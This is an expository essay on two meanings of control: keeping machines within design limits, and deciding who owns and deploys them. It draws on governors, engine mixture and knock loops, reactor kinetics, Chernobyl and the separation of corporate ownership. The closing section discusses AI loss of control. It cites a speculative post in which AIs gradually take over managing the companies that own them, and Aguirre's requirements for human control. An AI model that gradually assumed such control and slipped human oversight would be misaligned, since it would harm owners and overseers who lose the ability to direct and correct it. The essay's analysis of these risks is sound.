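# Operational control of a technology and control over its deployment and ownership

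## Two meanings of "control"

"Control" of a technology can mean keeping a machine's behaviour within set limits, or it can mean deciding who may own the machine and what they may do with it. Different people can hold each kind of control. At the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southeastern Ukraine, engineers try to keep the reactors within safe limits while Russia and Ukraine dispute who owns the plant. The Moscow Times' *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant Relying on Generators Again After Losing Internal Power Supply* (2026) reports that the Russian-controlled plant was using backup generators to cool the reactors in November 2026. Keeping the reactors cool and settling who owns the plant are separate problems, and solving one would not by itself solve the other.

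Different fields define "control" differently. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the definitions. In the military, control is a commander's authority over part of what other units do. In management textbooks, it is the process by which managers make sure their staff carry out a strategy. In control engineering, it means manipulating an input to make some output of a system behave in a desired way. The paper itself defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is broad enough to cover all of these. However, setting a goal and achieving it are separate jobs, often done by different people.

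### Operational control, deployment control and ownership

*Operational control* is the ability to keep a running machine's behaviour within set limits by design, sensing and correction. These *design limits* are the ranges of speed, pressure, temperature, power or permitted actions within which the machine's builders meant it to run safely. Operational control belongs mostly to the *operator*, the person or body that runs the machine from hour to hour, and to the engineers who designed it. They exercise it through gauges, valves, brakes, automatic shutdowns and training. Failures of operational control appear in the machine itself, as when a boiler bursts or an engine races past its rated speed.

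*Deployment control* is the authority to decide whether people may use a technology, who may use it, where, and for what purpose. A ministry, a company's management or a customer with the right contract can hold this authority. They exercise it through licences, orders, contract terms, export bans and withholding money. Deployment control can fail even when the machine works perfectly. This happens when people use the machine in a place or for a purpose that someone with authority forbade but cannot stop, or that nobody had the authority to forbid.

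*Ownership* is legal title to a technology, with the right to exclude others and take the gains. The owner may be a person, a company or a state, and relies on registries, courts and ultimately the police. Ownership has failed when the owner can no longer exclude others or take the gains, even if courts still recognise the title.

### Where a feedback loop gets its target

Most operational control works by means of a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a device measures a machine's output, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. The target is the *set point*. A thermostat is the usual example, and a laboratory water bath that should stay near 37 °C makes a simple case. Call the set point r and the measured temperature y. The thermostat works with the error,

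e = r − y,

and follows a rule such as: switch the heater on when e rises above half a degree, and off when e falls below minus half a degree. Now someone lowers a cold flask into the bath. The thermostat has no way to anticipate the flask. The water cools, e passes half a degree, the heater comes on, and the temperature climbs back until the rule switches the heater off again. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things, uses this same bath to explain what he calls regulation by error: the regulator learns of a disturbance only from the damage the disturbance has begun to do.

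That rule does not determine r. A target can also be more elaborate than a single number. For example, one might require the bath to stay between 36 and 37 °C and to return to that range within a minute if something displaces it by ten degrees. This extra requirement also comes from outside the loop. Ashby writes that a self-correcting mechanism has its aim "given by other considerations". A room used as an incubator has to stay hot and one used as a refrigerator has to stay cold, but an engineer could not tell from studying the mechanism which of the two somebody needs.

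Ashby then concludes that a perfect regulator gives the controller complete control over the outcome. Suppose a controller C chooses the target, a regulator R acts on that choice, and disturbances D affect the outcome E. If R is perfect, E takes the value C picks, regardless of D. C can also get a sequence of values, such as *a, b, a, c*. Better engineering of the loop therefore increases the power of whoever sets the target, even if that person knows nothing about heaters. That power also depends on the equipment, since a set point of 37 °C achieves very little when the heater is broken. Most real regulators fall somewhere between these cases, and Ashby spends the rest of the book on them.

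On 30 August 2022, when it was about 90 °F outside, Tony Talarico of Arvada, Colorado, tried to turn the temperature down at home. His thermostat displayed a message about an "energy emergency" and stayed at 78 or 79. He could normally override such a message, but this time he could not. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* put the number of customers affected at 22,000. All of them had joined a voluntary programme run by Xcel, their electricity company, and Boston 25 News reported that each received a $100 credit for enrolling. Nothing in Talarico's account suggests a fault in the thermostat, which was holding a temperature that Xcel had chosen. Xcel had to keep peak electricity demand within a limit, so for those hours it used the set points of the home temperature control loops to correct demand in a larger loop.

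### Owners who do not decide

Those customers had agreed to hand over a decision, but shareholders in large companies mostly lost theirs without agreeing to. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Berle and Means, 1932) contrasts the typical nineteenth-century firm, whose few owners managed it themselves or chose its managers, with the corporation that pools the wealth of tens or hundreds of thousands of investors under one management. The investor in such a corporation surrenders wealth to the people who control it and may become "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

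Gardiner Means, the economist of the pair, had worked out the concepts and the numbers a year earlier. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, starts with a child who inherits a business. The child owns the business but has almost no power over it, while a guardian with little stake in it has great power. Economists had spoken only of owners and managers, but Means wanted three concepts: "ownership or interest, control or power, and management or action". These correspond loosely to ownership, deployment control and operational control, because Means was writing about power over a whole enterprise and counted commercial decisions as management along with the running of machines.

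The Pennsylvania Railroad was his most extreme case. At the end of 1929 its largest shareholder held 0.34 per cent of the stock, the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent, and all the directors combined could have held at most 0.7 per cent. The directors' power came from the way shareholders voted. A small shareholder could stay at home, attend the annual meeting and cast a vote that had almost no effect, or sign the vote over to a committee picked by management. That committee's votes elected the directors, so management could virtually name its own successors.

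Means sorted the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies by who controlled them. He classified 44 per cent of the companies, with 58 per cent of the wealth, as controlled by their managements. Groups that owned half or more of the stock controlled only 11 per cent of the companies and 6 per cent of the wealth. He admitted that many of these classifications were careful guesses, and his information was weakest for the industrial companies. Owners could still sometimes resist management. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., with 14.5 per cent of the voting stock, removed the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, but only after an expensive public campaign for other shareholders' votes. A less wealthy and less famous holder of the same stake might well have lost.

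Someone with complete power over a machine may own only the company that holds legal title to it. Henry Ford and his family owned all the shares of the Ford Motor Company, but Means points out in a footnote that the company legally owned the factories and Ford himself owned none.

Tsuk (2005) observes that legal scholars remember *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* for its account of the separation of ownership from control, and tend to forget that it also called attention to corporate power. Managers acquired the powers that shareholders lost, including the power to decide what the company's machines were for.

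A lease can separate ownership of a machine from control over its use. Accountants have had to define that control because a company that leases a machine must normally show the lease on its balance sheet. *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases* says that a customer controls the use of a machine if the customer has the right to substantially all the economic benefits from using it and the right to direct its use. Directing its use means being able to change what the machine produces, how much, when and where, and whether it produces anything at all. The right to operate or maintain the machine does not ordinarily count on its own, even if that work is essential, because decisions about operation often depend on decisions about use.

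To illustrate the test, IFRS describes a ship on a five-year contract. The owner operates and maintains the ship and is responsible for its safe passage, and the contract forbids the customer to run it or hire another operator. The customer decides what cargo the ship carries and whether, when and to which ports it sails. Under this test, the customer controls the use of the ship, although it neither owns nor operates it. The owner keeps a small share of deployment control, because the contract rules out hazardous cargo and waters with a high risk of piracy. If the contract instead covered a single voyage from Rotterdam to Sydney, with the cargo and dates already specified, the customer would be buying transport and would not control the use of the ship.

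In two of the other examples, operating and deploying are hard to separate. In one, a customer rents a truck for a week to take a specified load from New York to San Francisco. The contract settles the purpose, leaving only choices such as speed, route and rest stops, and the customer counts as directing the use by driving the truck. In the other, a solar farm's design settles whether, when and how much electricity it produces, so no choices are left. The supplier owns and operates the farm, but IFRS treats the customer as directing its use because the customer designed it. Deployment decisions can therefore pass to the operator when the contract leaves nothing else open, and a designer can make them before the machine runs. The test also covers only rights, not physical control. If a crew sailed the ship to a port that the customer never chose, the customer would have a good legal claim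 but no control of the ship.

### Four combinations and two conflations

If operational control and deployment control are separate, a machine can be under either one without the other. In the table below, people govern the use of a machine when someone with recognised authority decides on that use and can enforce the decision. The cases without a source are hypothetical.

| | Someone governs the use | Nobody effectively governs the use |
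|---|---|---|
| **The machine stays within its limits** | A licensed power station runs steadily and produces the electricity its customer orders | Attackers use a working AI system against critical infrastructure, a kind of misuse that Chin and colleagues list |
| **The machine goes outside its limits** | Air Canada's chatbot issues discounts against company policy, an example from Chin and colleagues | A thief runs a stolen boiler with its safety valve jammed, and it bursts |

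The cyberattack could move to the lower row if the developer built the system to refuse such requests, because a system that carries them out has then gone outside its limits. For a boiler, the row depends on the pressure rating. But when the limits include which actions are permitted, somebody has to decide what to permit before anyone can tell whether the machine is within them.

The table shows that the combinations are possible, but not how common they are or whether a change in one kind of control tends to cause a change in the other. People often assume an answer to this last question, usually one of two.

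Steady output is good evidence that a control loop is following its set point, but it is no evidence about who chose the set point. Engineers overlook this difference when they say a machine is under control because it runs safely. People make the reverse mistake when they take an accident as proof that the wrong company or government owned the machine. The owner may have been the wrong one, but the accident doesn't prove it, because a cracked valve can burst a boiler whoever owns it.

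The owner of a machine controls it only if the owner also holds the decisions about its use, which the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders did not, and has an operator able to keep the machine within its limits. A state that nationalises a power station gains title when the law takes effect, but it still needs people who can run the plant. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) retells a story about Jessica, a composite of many real women. She is a teenager with an old laptop that she can't protect and can't afford to upgrade. Intruders take over the laptop and silently record her through its camera, microphone and keyboard, although she still owns it.

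Elkus uses her to contrast two traditions. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about machines that escape their designers' control, while critics from the late 1960s onward asked who the designers were and who benefited. These concerns led to two of the three main views of how the kinds of control relate. The first is that engineering control comes first, because nobody can govern the use of a machine that its own operators cannot keep within limits. The second is that ownership matters most, because a machine that works perfectly will serve whoever owns and deploys it. The third view draws on the kind of framework that Chin and colleagues propose. It treats operational control and deployment control as levels of one system, in which people at a higher level set the goals that the level below has to achieve.

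## How engines and reactors are kept within their limits

All three views assume that operators can keep a machine within its limits at least some of the time. They control an engine mainly by adjusting how much steam or fuel goes in. A reactor already has its fuel inside it, so its operators have to adjust how many further fissions each fission causes, and a small error compounds. Both jobs depend on feedback loops, and a badly adjusted loop can make a machine less steady than it would be without one.

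### The centrifugal governor

If weavers disconnect half the looms that a mill's steam engine drives, the engine speeds up because the steam pushes as hard as before against less resistance. In 1788 James Watt adapted the centrifugal governor, which millwrights already used on windmills, to correct this without anyone adjusting the steam valve by hand.

The engine turns a vertical spindle, from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and rise, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve a little. Less steam reaches the cylinder, and the engine slows until its driving force matches the smaller load. When the weavers reconnect the looms, the engine slows further, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

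The engine does not quite return to its old speed, though. The valve stays partly closed only while the balls stay further out, and the balls stay further out only while the engine runs faster than it did before. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), put this defect into an equation:

M dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V)

Here v is the engine's speed, V is the speed it should have, and M is the inertia of the moving parts. P is the driving force, R is the resistance of the load, and F is how strongly the device pushes back for each unit of excess speed. Once the speed settles, the left side is zero and

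v = V + (P − R)/F.

If V is 100 revolutions per minute, the leftover force P − R is 10 units and F is 5, the engine settles at 102. Doubling F lowers this to 101, but no finite F brings it to 100. Maxwell called such devices moderators and kept the word "governor" for those that remove the error completely.

To remove the error, the correction has to keep growing for as long as the engine runs fast. Modern engineers call this integral control, because the correction depends on the error added up over time. Maxwell's main example was a governor that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin built for electrical experiments. When the main shaft runs fast, spinning weights rub against a loose wheel and turn it, and the wheel tightens a brake. A hanging weight pulls the wheel the other way and loosens the brake. The wheel can rest only when the friction balances the hanging weight, and that happens at a single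 speed,

V = V₁ + W/F,

where V₁ is the speed at which the spinning weights begin to act on the wheel and W is the pull of the hanging weight. W therefore helps to fix the set point, and anyone who wants the shaft to run faster can hang a heavier weight.

### Maxwell's stability condition

Integral control can make the speed overshoot. The wheel keeps tightening the brake until the shaft has slowed to V, but by then the brake is too tight and the shaft keeps slowing. The hanging weight then loosens the brake, and the speed rises above V. Maxwell listed four things that a disturbance can do: grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing back and forth with growing swings, or swing with shrinking ones. In a good governor, every disturbance shrinks. Jenkin's governor could be adjusted to correct errors more and more quickly, but eventually it went into what Maxwell calls "a dancing motion" and the main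 shaft jerked.

To find out when this happens, Maxwell wrote one equation for the shaft and another for the wheel, and looked for disturbances that change with time as eⁿᵗ. The possible values of n are the roots of a cubic, or third-order, equation:

MBn³ + (MY + FB)n² + FYn + FG = 0

B is the inertia of the wheel, and G is the extra braking force for each unit the wheel turns. Y is the viscous drag on the wheel, which Jenkin supplied by hanging the weight in a thick liquid. If n is a negative number, the disturbance dies away. If n is a complex number a + ib, the disturbance is a swing whose size changes as eᵃᵗ, so it dies away only when a is negative. One root is always real and negative. The other two are safe only if

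(F/M + Y/B)(Y/B) > G/B.

The drag on the wheel has to be large enough relative to the strength of the brake. The same test works for any third-order system. If its characteristic equation is n³ + a₁n² + a₂n + a₃ = 0 and the three coefficients are positive, the system is stable exactly when a₁a₂ is greater than a₃.

If M, B, F and Y all equal 1, the stability condition becomes G < 2. With G = 1, each swing is about a third the size of the one before. With G = 2, the cubic factors into (n + 2)(n² + 1), and the swings continue indefinitely at the same size. With G = 3, each swing is about 60 per cent larger than the last, until the governor hits its stops. The swings grow because the brake is too strong for the amount of drag, not because anything has broken. The remedy is a thicker liquid, since doubling Y raises the limit on G from 2 to 6.

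Maxwell could not solve the problem completely for equations above the third degree. For a governor that combined two designs and had a fifth-degree equation, he found two necessary conditions but could not show that they were sufficient. He added that somebody had already built and used this governor. Edward Routh, a Cambridge mathematician, found the general test within a decade.

Engineers made little use of this theory at first. The control theorist Åström, in *Governors and Stability Theory*, puts the number of governors in 1868 at about 75,000, and quotes a historian's judgement that ordinary engineers remained unaware of the theory for many years. Maxwell had also studied governors for instruments more than those on factory engines. Ivan Vyshnegradskii, a Russian engineer who later became finance minister, analysed Watt's type in 1876 and derived rules that a builder could apply. Heavier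 balls, less friction in the governor and a lighter flywheel all make the engine less stable, and so does a design that holds the speed closer to constant as the load changes. A builder who polished the governor's joints to make it respond better could therefore have made the engine's speed swing up and down, which engineers call hunting.

Even a stable governor can keep an engine's speed constant only, in Maxwell's words, "within the working limits of the machine." If the load exceeds what the engine can drive with the valve wide open, the governor cannot maintain the speed. It also does not relieve excess pressure in the boiler. Boiler explosions were addressed separately, through safety valves, inspectors and laws.

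### The mixture in a petrol engine

One of the most important control loops in a modern car engine regulates the ratio of air to fuel. Petrol consists mostly of hydrocarbons, compounds of hydrogen and carbon that burn to carbon dioxide and water with the right amount of oxygen. Toyota's *Introduction to Combustion Chemistry* (2023), a training text for mechanics, gives the ideal ratio, called the stoichiometric ratio, as 14.7 pounds of air to one pound of fuel.

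The ideal air-fuel ratio depends on the fuel. For the petrol with 10 per cent ethanol that is common in the United States, *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2020) uses 14.1. Engineers therefore often work with λ, the actual ratio divided by the ideal one, and aim for λ = 1 whatever the fuel. A mixture with too much fuel is called rich (λ below 1), and one with too much air is called lean (λ above 1).

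A rich mixture leaves carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons in the exhaust. A slightly lean mixture produces more nitrogen oxides, which form when nitrogen and oxygen combine at high temperature. No single ratio minimises all the pollutants inside the cylinder, so cars have a three-way catalytic converter in the exhaust. It finishes burning the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons while removing oxygen from the nitrogen oxides. To do both at once, it needs a mixture very close to ideal. NAEI, the United Kingdom's inventory of air pollution, gives the permissible error as about 0.05 either side of an air-fuel ratio of 14.6.

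To keep the mixture in this window, the engine's computer estimates how much air is entering the cylinders and calculates how long the injectors should stay open. After the mixture burns, a sensor measures the oxygen in the exhaust. If there is too much, the computer holds the injectors open longer, and if there is too little, it closes them sooner. It also stores longer-lasting corrections, called trims, so a change of fuel or a worn injector does not upset the mixture for long.

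Delay makes the mixture hard to control. Fiengo, Grizzle and colleagues modelled such a loop at the University of Michigan and Ford in *Dual-UEGO Active Catalyst Control for Emissions Reduction*. Their formula gives a delay of about 0.12 seconds at 1,500 revolutions per minute for the mixture to pass through the engine and reach the sensor, which lags by about another quarter of a second. The computer is therefore always responding to a mixture that has already left the cylinder, and a strong correction would produce the growing swings Maxwell described. Fiengo and colleagues designed the controller to make the air-fuel ratio swing on purpose, by a total of about 0.2 every 1.5 seconds. That is wider than the NAEI's window, but a catalyst can store oxygen during the lean half of the swing and release it during the rich half, so the average ratio matters more than the ratio at any moment.

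The average air-fuel mixture can be wrong even when the control loop works correctly. Before exhaust gas reaches the catalyst, its chemistry makes this type of sensor read richer than the true mixture. At the ideal mixture, Fiengo and colleagues measured an error of 0.0057 in λ, or about 0.08 in the air-fuel ratio, which is more than the NAEI allows. A controller relying on that sensor would keep the reading on target but run the engine slightly lean, so the engine would emit more nitrogen oxides.

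The engineers corrected the first sensor's error by adding a second sensor behind the catalyst, where the reading is more accurate. A slower outer loop compares the two readings and adjusts the set point of the faster inner loop. In simulation, this converted 99.36 per cent of the hydrocarbons and 99.80 per cent of the nitrogen oxides, close to the catalyst's maximum of 99.56 and 99.92 per cent. Tests on two real engines gave similar results. The outer loop needs a target, usually the stoichiometric ratio, and the engineers chose to correct lean errors more strongly than rich ones because a lean error lets nitrogen oxides through.

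Engines run richer than the usual target when they are cold and when the driver demands high power. A λ of 0.85 to 0.91 can increase the maximum torque, but it also produces more carbon monoxide. Toyota tells mechanics to regard the extra carbon monoxide as normal under those conditions.

### Knock

Spark timing needs another control loop. The spark normally fires a little before the piston reaches the top of its stroke. Firing it earlier can extract more work from the fuel, but it also raises the pressure and temperature in the cylinder. Some of the fuel-air mixture may then ignite by itself, sending pressure waves through the cylinder that can damage the engine. This is called knock, and it is usually avoided by firing the spark later, which loses some efficiency.

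A controller can't tell exactly where the danger begins. Kassa, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Knock Intensity Distribution and a Stochastic Control Framework for Knock Control*, ran a single-cylinder engine at 247 combinations of load, fuel, compression and spark timing, and recorded 1,116 cycles at each. Knock varied widely from cycle to cycle even when the settings stayed the same, and the strength of knock in one cycle was almost no help in predicting the next. Small differences in temperature, leftover gas and mixing were enough to change how hard a cycle knocked.

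Production cars therefore listen for knock with a vibration sensor and react after it happens. Selmanaj, Panzani and colleagues, in *Adaptive and Unconventional Strategies for Engine Knock Control*, describe the conventional rule. After a knock, the controller delays the spark at once by, say, 1.5 degrees of crankshaft rotation. After every cycle without a knock, it moves the spark earlier by a much smaller step. If p is the proportion of cycles that the designer is willing to let knock, the steps should satisfy

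advance step = p/(1 − p) × delay step.

For p = 0.01, the advance is about 0.015 degrees, and the spark takes about a hundred cycles to return to its earlier timing, or eight seconds at 1,500 revolutions per minute. In an idealised engine that always knocks at the same timing, the spark would average 0.75 degrees later than the knocking point. Selmanaj and colleagues proposed advancing the spark quickly just after a knock and then more slowly, which by their formula would cut the average delay to about 0.33 degrees.

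The design limit here is p, the rate of harmful events that somebody has decided to accept. The rule doesn't determine this rate. Selmanaj and colleagues relate it to the structural strength of the engine and cite typical values between 0.1 and 2 per cent. A higher p improves fuel economy but exposes the metal to more shocks. Kassa and colleagues report that manufacturers generally choose caution, which increases fuel consumption.

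### Neutrons and reactivity

In a nuclear reactor, a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus such as uranium-235 and splits it. This process, called fission, releases heat and, on average, between two and three new neutrons, which can split further nuclei. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. When k is exactly 1, the reactor is *critical*, meaning that its power is steady. Power rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1.

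*Power Changes in a Critical Reactor*, a set of lecture slides on the CANDU, a Canadian reactor that uses heavy water, follows a typical thousand neutrons through one generation. Fissions by fast neutrons add 26 more. Then 27 leak out of the core, 96 are absorbed by nuclei while slowing down, and 70 are absorbed by pipes, water, instruments and control devices. The fuel absorbs the remaining 833. Of these, 383 cause fissions, each releasing 2.61 neutrons, which produces the next thousand.

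The water compartments that provide fine control absorb only about three of the original thousand neutrons. Raising the water level makes them absorb slightly more, which reduces k, and lowering it does the opposite. Control rods work on the same principle, using a solid material that absorbs neutrons strongly. Operators push the rods in to reduce k and pull them out to increase it.

*Reactivity* measures how far k is from 1. Kadak (2008), in *Reactor Kinetics and Control*, defines it as (k − 1)/k, while the CANDU slides use Δk = k − 1. The two are nearly equal when k is close to 1. A reactivity of 0.0005 means that each generation has 0.05% more neutrons than the last.

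Whether this is dangerous depends on how long a generation of neutrons takes. More than 99 per cent of the neutrons from fission are *prompt*, meaning they emerge at the moment of fission. In a heavy-water reactor, a prompt neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to slow down, travel through the core and cause another fission. The remaining neutrons are *delayed*, because they come from fission products that decay between a few tenths of a second and several minutes later. The *reactor period* is the time the power takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72.

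### A worked example

Start with a heavy-water reactor at steady power P₀, and add a reactivity of 0.0005. After n generations the power is P₀kⁿ. If each generation lasts ℓ seconds and Δk is small, this is nearly the same as

P = P₀eᵗ/ᵀ, with period T = ℓ/Δk.

If all the neutrons were prompt, with a lifetime of 0.001 seconds, the period would be 0.001/0.0005 = 2 seconds. The power would grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, in ten seconds, which is too fast for any practical control system to handle.

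Now include the delayed neutrons. Let them be a fraction 0.007 of the total, with a mean delay of 12.5 seconds. The average lifetime of all the neutrons is then

0.993 × 0.001 + 0.007 × 12.5 ≈ 0.0885 seconds.

Nearly all of this comes from the delayed neutrons, so the slides drop the prompt term and use 0.0875 seconds. The period is then 0.0875/0.0005 = 175 seconds, and in ten seconds the power grows by a factor of e^(10/175), or about 1.06. Without the delayed neutrons, which make up seven in every thousand, the power would grow 148-fold in the same time.

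This calculation uses the *average lifetime approximation*, which treats every neutron as if it had the same average lifetime. In reality the prompt neutrons respond at once and the delayed ones later. A better formula treats them as two groups. With β for the delayed fraction and λ now standing for the decay rate (one divided by the mean delay, or 0.08 per second), the power first jumps within about a second by a factor of

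β/(β − Δk)

and then grows with period (β − Δk)/(λΔk). With the numbers above, that means a jump of about 8 per cent, a period of about 162 seconds and a total rise of about 15 per cent after ten seconds. The slides use a smaller delayed fraction for this step, 0.005, and get a jump of 11 per cent and a period of about 110 seconds.

So the simple approximation understates the rise by more than half, at least for a sudden step of this size. It is more accurate for the much smaller steps that control systems make. Its main conclusion still holds, because a rise of 15 per cent in ten seconds is slow enough to correct.

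In a CANDU reactor, the regulating system typically adds less than 0.00001 of reactivity every half second, and even if it fails it can't add more than about 0.0001 per second. It normally keeps the power from growing faster than about 0.8 per cent of its current value per second. If the rate reaches 8 per cent per second, the system drops absorber rods into the core. At 10 per cent an emergency shutdown system activates, and at 15 per cent a second one does.

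### Shutdown and prompt criticality

The same equation describes an emergency shutdown, with a negative reactivity. The rods and water compartments of a CANDU can together insert a reactivity of about −0.1. With β = 0.005, the power falls almost at once to 0.005/0.105, or about 5 per cent of its earlier value. It then declines more gradually, because delayed neutrons from earlier fissions continue to cause new ones. The fission products also keep producing heat as they decay, long after the chain reaction has stopped. This is why the reactors at Zaporizhzhia need electricity for cooling.

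Delayed neutrons protect a reactor only while it needs them to sustain the chain reaction. *CANDU Fundamentals*, a training manual, illustrates this with a steady reactor whose delayed neutrons suddenly vanish. With 0.65 per cent of its neutrons missing, 100 neutrons become 99.35 in the next generation, then 98.7, then 98. The prompt neutrons can't sustain the reaction until the delayed ones make up the difference. When operators add a little reactivity, the prompt neutrons still fall slightly short, so the delayed neutrons continue to limit how fast the power can rise.

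If the added reactivity is larger than the delayed fraction, the prompt neutrons no longer fall short. The condition for this is

(1 + Δk)(1 − β) = 1, or roughly Δk = β.

At that point the reactor is *prompt critical*. Beyond it, the power grows at a rate set by prompt neutrons, whose generations each last a thousandth of a second. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, the threshold is about k = 1.006, according to *Effect of Delayed Neutrons on Reactor Control*.

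An emergency shutdown would not solve this problem, because even fast systems take about a second to have an effect. *CANDU Fundamentals* calculates that a reactor running on prompt neutrons alone, with the same 0.0005 of reactivity as in the example, would go from 60 per cent of full power to almost 100 per cent in one second. Operational control of a reactor therefore depends on keeping it out of conditions in which no control system is fast enough, and the physics of the core has to provide much of that protection.

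### Temperature, steam and Chernobyl

When the core of a typical power reactor heats up, its reactivity falls without any action by the operators. Hotter uranium-238 captures more neutrons, leaving fewer to cause fissions. This happens almost immediately because the heat is produced in the fuel itself. The moderator, which slows neutrons down, heats up later, so Kadak lists the fuel's feedback as fast and the moderator's as slow. In a pressurised-water reactor, the moderator is ordinary water, which becomes less dense as it warms and slows fewer neutrons, reducing reactivity further.

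Both effects oppose a rise in power, and the delayed neutrons give them time to act. The effects also limit when the formulas above apply. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, cautions in its training material that the relation between reactivity and period holds only at low power, before temperature effects begin.

Steam bubbles, or voids, in a reactor's cooling water can raise or lower its reactivity. In a pressurised-water reactor, the water is also the moderator, so losing it weakens the chain reaction. The RBMK, the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, had graphite as its moderator. Its cooling water did little to slow neutrons but absorbed some of them. When the water boiled, the graphite went on slowing neutrons while the water absorbed fewer, so reactivity rose. The resulting increase in power produced more steam, which raised reactivity further. At low power, this effect outweighed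 the stabilising effect of the hotter fuel.

On 26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The reactor's power had fallen far below the level planned for the test, and a buildup of xenon, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, was keeping it low. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise the power. They reached about 200 megawatts of heat, some 6 per cent of the maximum, and went ahead with the test.

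This left the reactor with very few rods positioned to reduce the reactivity quickly. As the turbine slowed, the pumps it powered slowed too, and more of the cooling water turned to steam. The operators then pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods needed nearly 20 seconds to go all the way in, and each had a section of graphite below its absorbing part. As the rods began to descend, the graphite displaced water from the bottom of the core and at first increased the reactivity there. The power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

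Early estimates in the CANDU slides put the added reactivity at 0.03 and have power rising from 7 per cent to 10,000 per cent of full power in less than two seconds. *CANDU Fundamentals* estimates that the reactivity exceeded the threshold for prompt criticality by about 0.025. If a prompt generation lasted about a thousandth of a second, as in a CANDU, the period would have been 0.001/0.025, or 0.04 seconds, and the whole increase would have taken about 0.3 seconds. This calculation is rough, because the reactivity kept changing and differed between parts of the core, but it shows how much shorter the period was than the 175 seconds in the worked example.

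Both the operators' actions and the reactor's design contributed to the Chernobyl accident. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group at first put most of the blame on the operators, but in 1992 it shifted much of it to the design and to the failure to tell operators about the reactor's dangers. The RBMK had a positive void effect, meaning that it gained reactivity when its coolant boiled, but this did not make the explosion inevitable. CANDU reactors also gain reactivity when their coolant boils, but they have two independent shutdown systems that act much faster than the RBMK's rods did.

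The Chernobyl accident was a loss of operational control over a reactor whose ownership and deployment were not in dispute. The Soviet state owned the plant, employed its staff and had authorised its use.

### What perfect operation leaves undecided

None of the equations above has a variable for the machine's owner or purpose. The closest in Maxwell's is R, the resistance of the load, but a loom and a pump can have the same R. The reactor equations contain power, reactivity, time and the properties of neutrons. If the owner sells the engine or a new government takes over the reactor, all of these quantities can stay the same.

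People's purposes affect the targets. Somebody chose Jenkin's hanging weight, the air-fuel ratio and the acceptable rate of knock, and some carmakers secretly programmed their engines to use different settings during emissions tests. But a control loop can hold its target perfectly while the machine produces something nobody measures.

Burning a litre of petrol in an engine produces about 2.35 kilograms of carbon dioxide, based on the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of 8,887 grams per US gallon. The same figure follows from petrol's carbon content. A litre weighs roughly 0.74 kilograms and is about 87 per cent carbon, so it contains about 0.64 kilograms of carbon. Every 12 grams of carbon combine with oxygen to make 44 grams of carbon dioxide, so a litre produces 0.64 × 44/12, or about 2.35 kilograms.

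Tuning an engine to burn its fuel more completely very slightly raises the carbon dioxide it emits per litre, because carbon that would have left the exhaust as carbon monoxide or unburned fuel becomes carbon dioxide instead. An efficient engine burns fewer litres per kilometre, but its total emissions also depend on how far the driver chooses to go. The EPA's estimate of 4.6 tonnes per year for a typical American car assumes 11,500 miles of driving. Toyota's text says that ideal combustion would release only "harmless elements", which made sense when the concern was smog. The control loop holds the air-fuel mixture at 14.7 to 1 whether or not people consider carbon dioxide harmful.

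In a reactor that runs on natural uranium, the corresponding product is plutonium. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238. When one of its nuclei captures a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within days to plutonium-239, a material that can fuel reactors or bombs. A usual rule of thumb for such a reactor, if the fuel does not stay in it too long, is 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. A 40-megawatt reactor that runs for 80 per cent of the year therefore makes

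40 × 365 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 10,500 grams,

or about 10 kilograms per year. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor of this size.

A better-run reactor makes more plutonium, and one that never had to shut down would make about 13 kilograms. How long the operators leave the fuel inside may indicate their intentions. Plutonium-239 gradually captures neutrons too and turns into heavier isotopes that are less suitable for weapons, so a weapons programme usually removes its fuel early. An operator who mainly wants energy leaves it in longer. The control system can keep k at 1 on either schedule.

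## The view that engineering control comes first

People who hold that engineering control comes first argue that owning a machine gives no power if nobody can control it, because the machine will not do what its owner wants. They generalise from cases like Chernobyl, where the Soviet state owned the reactor but could not control it in the last seconds before the explosion. On this view, who owns a machine is worth arguing about only once somebody can control it.

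This is true of boilers but matters little, since a runaway boiler soon bursts and leaves its owner with scrap. It matters more for a machine that keeps working after people lose control of it. Many who hold this view today have in mind *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly everything, including business, science and war. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects earlier warnings about such machines, including one about possible military control of an ultra-intelligent machine (UIM): "he who controls the UIM will be controlled by it".

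An owner could also lose power without a dramatic escape. *A model of the final phase*, a speculative post about AI companies, describes AIs gradually taking on more of the management of the companies that own them. The Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders lost power to its managers in much the same way while keeping their shares.

Anthony Aguirre argues for this view at length in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre thinks the companies and governments racing to build AGI want both its products and deployment control, which is the power to decide who gets access to it and how those people use it. He thinks they wrongly assume that whoever develops AGI will be able to control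 it.

### Five requirements for control

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) lists five requirements for "meaningful human control" of a system: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown.

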